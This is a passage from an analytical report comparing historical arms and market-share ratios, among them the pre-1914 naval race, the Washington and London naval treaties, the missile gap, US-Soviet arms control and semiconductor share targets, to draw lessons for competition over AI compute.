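Historians disagree about how much the race mattered to British policy. According to Bönker, scholars of German policy still treat the German challenge as serious and the arms competition as real, while many historians of the Royal Navy play both down. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert, for example, argue that money, new technology, and worries about France and Russia shaped British policy in the early 1900s. Bönker accepts that Germany was not the main concern until well after 1906, but thinks it had become so by 1908.

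The building figures fit his dating. They also suggest that the ratio had more effect on how many ships Britain built than on whether there was a rivalry. British ministers changed their standard when it no longer suited them, and Churchill announced the 60% margin only after the Admiralty had been building to it. A German fleet within a day's sailing of the coast would have alarmed Britain even if it had never named a ratio. But once Churchill had publicly promised two ships for each extra German one, the response was nearly automatic, and a government that wanted to build fewer would have had to break that promise.

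A stated ratio may also have discouraged the challenger. Churchill wrote that nothing would dishearten Germany more than proof that its efforts would only leave it further behind. Reports by Hugh Watson, the British naval attaché in Berlin, seem to support this. Seligmann (2024) summarises his view that British resolve after 1912 had finally discredited those who wanted a still larger German fleet. But Watson was reporting what his superiors hoped to hear, and Germany also wanted the money for its army. Still, German programmes fell from four ships a year to two or three, and by 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction against Germany's 26.

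Britain won the naval race, but this did not prevent war in 1914. Bönker argues that the race did not cause the decision for war but left distrust that made diplomacy harder.

### The Washington ratio

After the First World War a new naval race began among the winners. The United States had started a huge shipbuilding programme in 1916, Japan was planning a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battle cruisers, and Britain was preparing to build in response. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 capital ships, 30 of them American. He based the proposed ratio between their fleets on existing strength, including ships under construction.

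Five countries signed the treaty in February 1922. It gave each a ceiling on the total tonnage of its capital ships and aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

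The countries also agreed not to start building capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, so the treaty limited growth in ship size, which Churchill's ratio had not.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at 70%, and 1.67 times as strong at 60%. By that rule, Japan could probably defend itself at 70% but probably not at 60%.

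Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and Japan's chief delegate, accepted 60% mainly because continuing the race would have been worse for Japan. The navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget, and the United States could outbuild Japan. Katō also reasoned that Japan could not pay for a war without foreign loans, and that only the United States could lend enough. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions, so Hughes knew he could hold out for 60%.

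Japan received two things in return. It kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, though the United States and Britain got extra modern ships to compensate. More importantly, the United States promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines, on Guam or on most of its other Pacific islands. Britain accepted the same limit for Hong Kong, and Japan for several of its outlying islands. The ban did not cover Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet fighting near Japan would therefore have no strong base of its own closer than Hawaii, some 3,400 nautical miles away. This made Japan's fleet stronger in its own waters, relative to the American fleet, than the 60% ratio alone would have.

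### The race moves to cruisers

The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. All three powers soon began building cruisers up to the maximum size. In 1927 a conference in Geneva failed to stop this building, because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones and the same total tonnage as Britain.

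The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed most of the gap. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and it extended the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936. Japan again asked for 70% of the American tonnage and received 60% in heavy cruisers, equality in submarines, and just under 70% for cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined. The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers so that Japan would stay near 70% in that class while the treaty lasted.

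The move to cruisers shows that a ratio covering only one kind of capacity can shift competition to another. The countries still saved money, because a 10,000-ton cruiser cost far less than a battleship and could not replace one. Not all of the savings came from the treaty, since the American Congress was already reluctant to pay for the 1916 programme.

### Why Japan left

Japanese officers who had opposed the Washington ratio saw 60% as an insult and a danger. They accused Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi of overriding the navy when he accepted the London terms, and a nationalist shot him in November 1930. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, Japan's leaders had less reason to value good relations with the other signatories, and opponents of the treaties took control of the navy.

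In 1934 Japan demanded the same naval ceiling as Britain and the United States. They refused because Japan had one ocean to defend and they had several. Japan gave notice of withdrawal that December, walked out of new talks in January 1936 and was free of the limits at the end of that year.

Japan soon fell further behind the United States. The treaty had also held back the United States, which for years had not even built as much as it was allowed. By 1941 Japanese planners expected their fleet to drop from about 70% of American strength that year to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. This forecast became an argument for attacking early.

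An agreed ratio does not always restrain building. In 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have a surface fleet 35% the size of Britain's. Germany's fleet was far smaller than that, so the agreement allowed it to expand, and Hitler cancelled the agreement in 1939 before Germany reached the limit.

### The same kind of number, with different results

Britain and Germany were closer to agreement on a ratio in 1912 than the United States and Japan were in 1921. The British and German goals overshot a compatible pair by about 7%. An American fleet five-thirds the size of Japan's and a Japanese fleet 70% of the American one overshoot by about 17%. Several other differences explain why the second pair signed a treaty:

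- **Consent.** The Washington powers bound themselves to a ratio, while Churchill and Tirpitz only stated opinions about one. Each side could still change its programme whenever it liked.
- **Ratios that all could meet.** The treaty replaced the conflicting goals with ceilings that every country could meet at once, and no country had to build in order to comply. Before 1914 each government chose its own ratio, and nobody had to make them fit.
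- **Countable ships.** A battleship took two years or more to build in a large shipyard, and the Washington treaty named the ships that each country could keep and defined how to measure a ton. In 1909 Britain was guessing about guns and materials. The treaty had no inspectors, however, and some Japanese cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit.
- **Cost pressure.** All the powers wanted relief from spending after the war. Germany was also short of money in 1912, when its treasury secretary resigned over naval spending, but Tirpitz and the Kaiser were able to ignore him.
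- **Compensation.** The limit on Pacific bases gave Japan security that it could not get through tonnage. Germany wanted British neutrality, which Britain could not give without endangering France.

Compensation was probably the most important factor in securing agreement on the ratio, since Japan seems unlikely to have accepted 60% if the United States had a fortified base in the Philippines. Compensation was also easier to find in the Pacific, where distance protected both sides, than in the North Sea, where Britain and Germany were close together and Germany already had the strongest army in Europe.

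Compute is harder to count than battleships. Estimates of China's share differ by a factor of about two, and a government can hide chips more easily than a 35,000-ton ship. A ratio for compute would have to cover the efficiency of chips as well as their number, or competition could shift to what each chip can do.

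## Nuclear forces: from the missile gap to equal ceilings

The naval powers could usually count one another's finished battleships, but in the late 1950s American officials had to guess how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. Their guesses were far too high and helped to justify a large American force. Nuclear weapons also offer better evidence on safety than battleships, because commanders had to choose between keeping them ready for instant use and making them hard to set off by accident.

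### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That November, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. The United States planned to have 65 in 1961.

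Americans called this supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reproduces a CIA history that compares a February 1960 forecast with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by US intelligence | Forecast by the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
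| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

No solid evidence supported the original figure of 500. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan explains that analysts had earlier forecast about 500 Soviet bombers, partly because they thought the Soviets would need that many to attack American bases and cities. When the bombers did not appear, Air Force intelligence kept the number and applied it to missiles.

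Estimates also tended to suit the service that made them. In August 1960 the Air Force, which wanted a large missile force, forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963. The CIA forecast 400, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, forecast 200. Nobody had identified an operational ICBM outside the Soviet test range, but American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so this did little to show which forecast was right.

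Satellite photographs, which began in August 1960, settled much more. The new estimate, in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers and correctly forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The Air Force still believed there were about 50, partly because it took aggressive Soviet foreign policy as a sign of many missiles. In mid-1961 the United States had 42 ICBMs, and the gap was about ten to one in its favour.

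### A thousand Minutemen

Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programmes that Washington started or sped up because of the Soviet successes of 1957. Democrats campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and John F. Kennedy won the presidency. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, soon examined the evidence. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalls telling reporters that the gap favoured the United States. Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress in March 1961 to speed up work on missile submarines and double the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM that could be kept in an underground silo.

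That September, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed 900 Minutemen in silos and 100 mobile ones by 1967. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 mobile ones. McNamara rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviets in a surprise attack, partly because it might provoke an arms race. But he also wrote that "we have no intention of letting ourselves be seriously out-numbered". He expected the Soviets to have 200 to 400 ICBMs in mid-1964, and checked that the United States would have as many as they did even if the Air Force's forecast of about 850 was right. Like Britain in 1909, the United States was planning against the highest plausible estimate of its rival's strength.

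It is hard to say how much of the American force was due to the false gap. A critic in The New York Review of Books accused McNamara of speeding up the arms race by giving in to Kennedy over the gap. McNamara himself said in 1967 that the country would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known Soviet plans in 1961. But the programme continued after the correction of September 1961. In late 1962 TIME reported that the United States had 200 ICBMs ready, at least twice the estimated Soviet number, and was aiming for more than 1,000. The gap probably did more to start the buildup than to set its final size. By the time McNamara chose that size, he was bargaining with the Air Force and guarding against what the Soviets might build later.

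The Soviets did build up later, especially after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 exposed their weakness. American forecasts then became too low. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected 600 to 700 Soviet launchers in 1968, compared with 514 to 582 in the official estimate, and the Soviets exceeded both figures. By 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States, which had stopped at 1,000 Minutemen and 54 larger Titans. The Americans added no launchers in response, but they began putting several warheads on each missile.

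### Readiness against safety

The missile gap made American bombers look vulnerable. Kaplan describes an estimate that 100 Soviet ICBMs could destroy almost every base of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and ICBMs. SAC responded in part with airborne alert, keeping about a dozen B-52s loaded with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times.

These flights led to several accidents. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two bombs went through most of the steps that lead to detonation. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) cites a government engineer's later finding that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe.

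In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the Navy took about 80 days to recover another bomb from the sea. McNamara wanted to end airborne alert, but the military objected, and SAC cut the number of flights instead. In January 1968 a B-52 caught fire and crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The explosives in all four bombs went off and contaminated the ice. SAC then stopped flying nuclear weapons on alert.

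Scott Sagan points out in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the Thule accident could have been even more dangerous. The bomber was watching a radar station that would warn of a Soviet attack. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the station, commanders in the United States might have thought the attack had begun. SAC had added the flights to avoid misreading a loss of contact with the radar, but had apparently overlooked that a crash could cause the same mistake.

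Safer designs also came slowly. Schlosser describes how the demand that a nuclear weapon always work when a president orders its use conflicts with the demand that it never explode otherwise. Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, developed a safer electrical system in the early 1970s. It included a "strong link", which blocks power to the detonators until it receives a particular signal, and a "weak link", which fails early in a fire so the bomb cannot detonate. Sandia warned in 1974 that older bombs carried by aircraft might not be safe in an accident. Yet in 1990 an expert panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell found that only about half the American stockpile had the new system.

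The panel's clearest example of a trade-off was a warhead for the Trident submarine missile. The Navy had chosen an explosive that was easier to set off by accident, because the safer kind was heavier and would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

SAC also resisted coded locks, which prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. It feared that the locks would delay or prevent retaliation. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, but SAC's bombers did not get them until the 1970s. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that SAC had set the unlocking code for its missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has disputed this.

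The Soviet Union had its own disaster in October 1960, when a new ICBM exploded on its launch pad, killing the commander of the Soviet missile forces and dozens of others. Engineers had been repairing the missile while it was fueled, under pressure to launch it before a national holiday. This is perhaps the most direct case of haste killing people, though the pressure came from a political deadline as well as from the arms race.

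### Safety measures during the rivalry

Other evidence goes against the idea that competition always crowds out safety. In the late 1950s American weapon designers began working to ensure that an accidental explosion at one point in a bomb would not cause a nuclear explosion. They ran secret experiments on this during a pause in nuclear testing. The work seems to have succeeded, because the explosives in six bombs went off at Palomares and Thule without a nuclear explosion.

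The rivals also shared some safety measures. In December 1962, Pentagon official John McNaughton described the coded locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would adopt something similar. A lock on Soviet weapons made Americans safer without making the weapons more powerful. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to improve their safeguards and warn each other of accidents that might start a war.

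The Defense Department's list of serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980 has 32 entries, and 31 date from 1968 or earlier. The rivalry continued in the 1970s, with thousands of new warheads, so the number of weapons alone does not explain the accidents. The military had changed how it handled them. By 1968 the United States had missiles in silos and submarines that could survive a surprise attack, so it no longer needed bombers in the air to be sure of retaliating. Safety had suffered mainly because the United States feared losing its force all at once, and much less because it wanted more missiles than the Soviets.

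### Unequal ceilings in 1972

By the late 1960s both countries were also developing defences against missiles. In the Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara described an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which the Soviets would respond to a heavy American defence by adding enough missiles to cancel it out. In May 1972 President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each. The two countries later reduced the limit to one site each.

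They also signed a five-year agreement on offensive missiles. The two deals are together known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The missile agreement froze ICBM launchers at 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. It also capped submarine launchers at 950 and 710, respectively, but each side could reach its cap only by scrapping older launchers. The Soviets could therefore keep 2,358 launchers in all, and the Americans 1,710.

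The United States let the Soviet Union have 38% more launchers because the agreement left out most American advantages. The United States had about three times as many long-range bombers, more than twice as many strategic warheads, and aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. It also had no plans to build more launchers during the agreement's five years, so the freeze stopped only Soviet building.

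Each side monitored the other with satellites and other equipment outside the rival's territory, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or hide their weapons from it. They counted launchers because satellites could detect a silo or a submarine under construction, but not a missile in a warehouse or the number of warheads inside a nose cone. Competition shifted to warheads, much as the naval treaties had shifted it from battleships to cruisers. Both countries put more warheads on each missile, and the Soviet warhead total more than doubled by 1980.

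### The demand for equality

Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal numbers. In September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 to adopt his amendment, a request that the president seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The amendment made a goal defined relative to the Soviet Union part of American policy, even though the United States had more warheads at the time.

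SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, met the demand. It allowed each country 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The Soviets had 2,504 and the Americans 2,283, so the Soviets would have had to scrap 254 and the Americans 33. In return, the Soviets kept 308 launchers for very large ICBMs, a type the Americans did not have, but they gave up their demand to count American aircraft in Europe and the British and French nuclear forces.

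The treaty dealt with hidden warheads through a counting rule. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted against a lower limit of 1,200. The treaty also banned encrypting the radio signals from missile tests if this would hinder verification. The Senate never voted on the treaty, because Carter asked for a delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both countries mostly kept to its limits anyway until 1986.

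The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set the equal ceiling at zero. It eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. In exchange, the United States gave up the Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Inspectors could visit bases at short notice and watch the gates of one missile plant in each country around the clock. A ceiling of zero is easier to verify than a ratio, since finding a single banned missile proves a violation. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

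New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year, during which inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, and the two sides exchanged data twice a year. When the treaty took effect in 2011, Russia had 1,537 warheads by its counting rules and 521 missiles and bombers, already below both limits. The United States had 1,800 warheads and 882 missiles and bombers, above both. The treaty gave Russia a legal limit on a richer rival and let the United States see Russia's forces better than it otherwise could. Russia had also wanted limits on American missile defences but did not get them.

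Each of these deals gave the weaker or more worried side something other than equal numbers. SALT I left some weapons out of its limits, SALT II let the Soviet Union keep its large missiles, and the INF Treaty removed a particular threat.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without limits on their strategic weapons. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, an August 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

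Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva says the United States has confirmed that it is ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again, according to a Russian state media report (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement would take a long time and should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

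The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). The article also reports that China has long refused formal talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller.

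A third large arsenal makes equality much harder to define. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, notes that the United States paid no attention to China's nuclear expansion when New START took effect. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on equality with the United States, both could succeed only if China had none. The American goal would resemble Britain's old two-power standard, with the added problem that one of the two rivals wants parity.

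### How much is enough?

Nuclear rivals could accept limits partly because extra weapons stopped adding much to deterrence. A country has a secure second-strike force if it can absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society. McNamara (1967) said in the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* that 400 weapons of about one megaton would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, at a time when American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons.

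McNamara's 1961 plan shows how quickly returns diminished. He compared his proposed force for 1967, which had 4,180 weapons on alert, with the force the services wanted, which had 5,890. The table gives the expected damage in his middle case, after a Soviet first strike.

| Soviet target | Destroyed by McNamara's force | Destroyed by the services' force |
|---|---|---|
| Industry in large cities | 79% | 79% |
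| Bomber bases | 94% | 99% |
| Missiles in hardened sites | 7% | 25% |

The larger force did no more damage to industry, but it destroyed over three times the percentage of hardened missile sites. Whether a force is large enough therefore depends on its purpose. The plan listed 200 targets in Soviet cities for both 1965 and 1967, so the number of weapons needed for retaliation was close to an absolute goal. But the number of hardened missile sites was expected to rise from 200–500 to 400–1,100. A country that wants to destroy its rival's missiles must keep adding weapons as the rival does.

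Even the force needed for retaliation depends partly on the size of the rival's arsenal, because a rival with enough accurate warheads could destroy missiles in their silos. In McNamara's middle case, about 36% of the alert weapons reached their targets, so delivering 400 weapons would have taken about 1,100. In his worst case, 15% did, so delivering 400 would have taken about 2,600. Submarines make the requirement less sensitive to the size of the rival's arsenal, because extra warheads are little use against submarines the rival can't find.

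China's history suggests that a government can act on this logic. China kept at most a few hundred warheads for decades while the superpowers had tens of thousands, although its recent expansion may mean it no longer considers a small force safe. Powell's model also predicts that states will tolerate unequal gains when war would be very costly. But the Jackson amendment shows that having enough weapons does not end concern about relative position. Senators who knew that the United States could destroy the Soviet Union still wanted equal numbers.

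Compute has no obvious equivalent to the 400 weapons. More compute can keep producing better models, faster research and more services for sale, even if each addition helps less than the one before. A government could decide how much it needs for a fixed task, such as running its tax system or testing foreign models for dangerous abilities, and make that an absolute target. But the compute needed to defend against cyberattacks probably grows with the attacker's compute.

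Sufficiency might come from something other than compute. A secure nuclear force makes a gap in compute easier to tolerate, as long as AI cannot disable that force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could also deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. A state would not need to match its rival's compute to make this threat. But it could not demonstrate a cyberattack in advance without helping the rival block it, and a strike on a data centre could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

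## Semiconductor market-share goals since 1986

The naval and nuclear ratios applied to countries that might have fought each other, but governments have also set share goals against allies, most often in semiconductors. In 1986 the United States got Japan to accept a 20% target for foreign chips in the Japanese market, and since 2021 the European Union has aimed for 20% of world production of the most advanced chips. These cases help show whether a share goal leads to racing when neither side expects a war.

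### A fifth of Japan's market

Between 1978 and 1986, American companies' share of the market for DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers, fell from 70% to 20%, while Japan's share rose from under 30% to about 75%. The American industry complained that Japanese firms were dumping chips (selling them abroad at unfairly low prices) and that Japan's own market was closed. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) reports that in 1984 American producers made 83% of chip sales in the United States and 55% in Europe, but only 11% in Japan.

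The industry had no direct proof of illegal barriers. Irwin points out that the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that each country's firms dominated their home market. Japanese firms had 12% of the American market that year, about the same as the American share in Japan. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan says instead that Japan held 20% of the American market and Washington wanted an equal share of Japan's.

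The main text of the 1986 semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan only encouraged Japanese firms to give foreign sellers more opportunities. The market-share figure appeared in a secret side letter, which the database The World and Japan publishes as *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter*. In it, Japan "recognizes" the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies will have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market in five years. Japan says it considers this possible and would welcome it, but that the result depends on competition and on the efforts of sellers, buyers and both governments.

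Japan could therefore treat the 20% as a forecast, while many Americans treated it as a promise. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* describes supporters who believed the United States could impose sanctions if the share fell short, although the agreement contained no such guarantee.

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had no legal power to make companies buy foreign chips or stop them from exporting at low prices. It surveyed their purchasing plans and urged them to buy more foreign chips, with little effect at first. President Reagan feared that Congress would see another failed agreement with Japan, and in April 1987 he put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports. Kunkel, in *Semiconductor agreement*, calls these the first such sanctions on Japan since the Second World War. Irwin mentions reports that MITI was secretly pleased, because the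 tariffs showed Japanese firms that they should follow its instructions.

When the agreement came up for renewal in 1991, the two sides disagreed about how close the foreign share was to 20%. Tech Monitor reported that the American industry put it at 13.1% and Japan put it at 17.9%. The shortfall was more than three times as large by the American figure as by the Japanese one.

The 1991 agreement openly mentioned the 20% figure, with the qualification that it was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor", and moved the deadline to the end of 1992. Bartl argued in *The 1991 U.S. Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that sanctions would probably be counterproductive by then, and that success depended partly on American firms making chips that Japanese customers wanted. Almost everyone expected the target to be missed, but the foreign share reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992. Irwin thinks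 the likely causes were MITI's pressure on buyers and a larger American presence in Japan. He finds little evidence that Japanese demand had shifted towards products that Americans made better.

The target changed who sold chips in Japan, but it did not lead either country to build faster. The same agreement's anti-dumping rules reduced production, because MITI told Japanese firms to make fewer chips in order to raise export prices. This earned the firms an estimated $1.2 billion in profit on one type of memory chip in 1988, which they could spend on research. The high prices also helped South Korean firms enter the market and made American computer makers pay more for memory. Most American companies that had left the DRAM business stayed out. Irwin credits the later recovery of the American chip industry mainly to its move into microprocessors and other specialised chips.

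The European Community also objected and filed a complaint. In 1988, a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) found that Japan's monitoring of export prices to third countries broke world trade rules.

### Mastanduno's three cases

In a 1991 study, Michael Mastanduno used three disputes from about 1989 to examine whether concern about relative gains shaped American policy towards Japan in other high-technology industries. Japan was an ally under American military protection, but many Americans had come to see it as an economic rival. At a 1991 hearing of the Senate Finance Committee, one speaker said that the United States had won the arms race with the Soviet Union but was neck and neck with Japan and Germany in an economic race. Mastanduno expected concern about relative gains to grow as America's economic lead and the Soviet threat shrank.

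The first was over the FSX, a fighter aircraft that the United States and Japan had agreed in 1988 to develop together from the American F-16. Critics in Congress and the Commerce Department feared that Japan would use the technology to build a civilian aircraft industry. This concern about relative gains led President George H. W. Bush to renegotiate the agreement, though he did not cancel it. He obtained a clearer promise of about 40% of the production work for American firms and limited Japan's access to some of the aircraft's software.

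American satellite companies were ahead, and Japan's government was buying from Japanese firms to help them catch up. The United States threatened trade sanctions, and in 1990 Japan agreed to let foreign companies compete for government satellite contracts, except those for research satellites. This outcome fits the relative gains argument best, because the United States acted to protect an existing lead.

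Concern about relative gains did not determine US policy on high-definition television. Japan was ahead, and American electronics companies asked for more than $1 billion in public support, warning that losing this market would also weaken the country in chips and displays. Some officials, especially in the Pentagon, agreed, but the Bush administration refused because it opposed government support for particular industries.

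The concern was present in all three disputes, so whether it affected policy depended on what acting on it required. Renegotiating a contract or opening a foreign market cost the Treasury little and fitted the administration's belief in free trade, while a television programme would have been expensive and conflicted with that belief. These obstacles are weaker today, since the United States now gives chipmakers large grants. The cases also come from an unusually anxious period. Porges, a former American trade official, describes 1989 as the year when harsher views of Japan became respectable in Washington. Lobbying could also explain part of the result, as with the Tokyo Round codes, because aircraft and satellite companies stood to gain from a tougher line.

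### Europe's 20%

The European Commission set its current chip goal in 2021: the EU should make at least 20%, by value, of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips by 2030. This became the main objective of the Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023 and aims to attract at least €86 billion of public and private investment. A 2013 strategy had tried to bring Europe's share of chip production closer to its share of the world economy. European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but capacity elsewhere grew faster, so Europe's share fell.

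The European Court of Auditors reviewed the policy in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) and found that the target and its starting point measured different things. The Commission had described 20% as a doubling from 10%, but the 10% was the share of revenue across the whole chip supply chain that went to companies headquartered in the EU. The target was for advanced chips made in the EU. In 2020, the EU could not make chips more advanced than 22 nanometres, while the most advanced plants, in Taiwan and South Korea, were already at 5 nanometres.

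The auditors thought Europe was very unlikely to reach 20%, and cited a July 2024 Commission forecast of 11.7% in 2030, again measured by revenue across the supply chain. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) shows how much Europe's share depends on the measure used.

| What is counted | Recent position | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of EU companies across the supply chain | 11.7% (2023) | 11.6% |
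| Chipmaking capacity in the EU | 8.1% (2023) | 8.1% |
| Production of the most advanced chips in the EU | Very limited | Very limited |

European capacity is expected to rise by 30%, from 1.07 million wafers a month in 2023 to 1.39 million in 2030 (a wafer is the disc of silicon on which chips are made). If that is 8.1% of the world total, the rest of the world will have a capacity of about 15.8 million. For a 20% share, Europe would need a quarter of that, or 3.9 million, which is 3.7 times its 2023 capacity. The auditors also say that capacity would have to roughly quadruple. They cite an estimate by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery, that it would take $66 billion of investment by 2030 to hold an 8% share and $264 billion to reach 20%.

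The Commission proposed the latest revision, Chips Act 2.0, in June 2026. Its general objectives are to make the industry more competitive and prepare for shortages, and neither includes a percentage. But the 20% target remains EU policy, and the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) says the proposal should help the EU meet it. The plan includes a factory for leading-edge chips, but pilot production there might begin between 2030 and 2033, too late to help meet the target.

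### The American goal

The United States set a similar goal for leading-edge logic chips, the kind that run AI models. In February 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the country should make about 20% of them by 2030, up from none at the time. The Biden administration later said the country was on track to make almost 30% by 2032.

Her successor, Howard Lutnick, changed the denominator to the number of chips the United States uses. In 2025 he proposed that the country make about half of them and get the other half from Taiwan. In January 2026, when the two governments reached a trade deal, he spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwanese officials rejected both figures. The United States was asking a friendly government to give up part of a market, as it had in 1986.

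### European cloud providers

The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act sets the EU's newest share goal, which is to raise the European share of cloud and AI computing services to 30% by 2035. The Commission (2026) reports that European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies hold over 70%.

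The Commission's own analysis does not project that European cloud providers will double their market share from 15% to 30%. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, their share rises to 17% in the most optimistic scenario, stays at 15% in the baseline and falls to 10% in the pessimistic one.

The proposal's security rules may be one reason for the gap. The proposal sorts public-sector uses of cloud services into four levels of sovereignty, and companies with a parent outside the EU would not qualify for the top two. The Commission estimates, from talks with three public authorities, that those two levels cover only 10% of uses. American companies could still compete for most government work and for private customers.

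This goal counts compute by provider, so a new American data centre in Europe would work against it but help meet the proposals for Europe to host a set share of world compute.

### Subsidies, duplicate plants and old percentages

Governments have competed with subsidies. The auditors' overview of national strategies up to May 2024 lists about €135 billion in Chinese state investment funds, €52 billion in South Korean tax incentives and, in the United States, €37 billion in manufacturing grants plus a 25% tax credit. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report*, in its evaluation of the first Chips Act, gives subsidy-driven competition from other countries as one reason for the law.

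It is much less clear that the percentages caused this spending. A chip shortage during the pandemic had cut Germany's car production to levels last seen in 1975, and governments also worried about relying on Taiwan. They would probably have offered subsidies even without a share goal. The 20% goal also gave European governments little direction. In the countries the auditors visited, national plans did not say how much each country would contribute to the goal, and the Commission controls only about €4.5 billion of the planned €86 billion.

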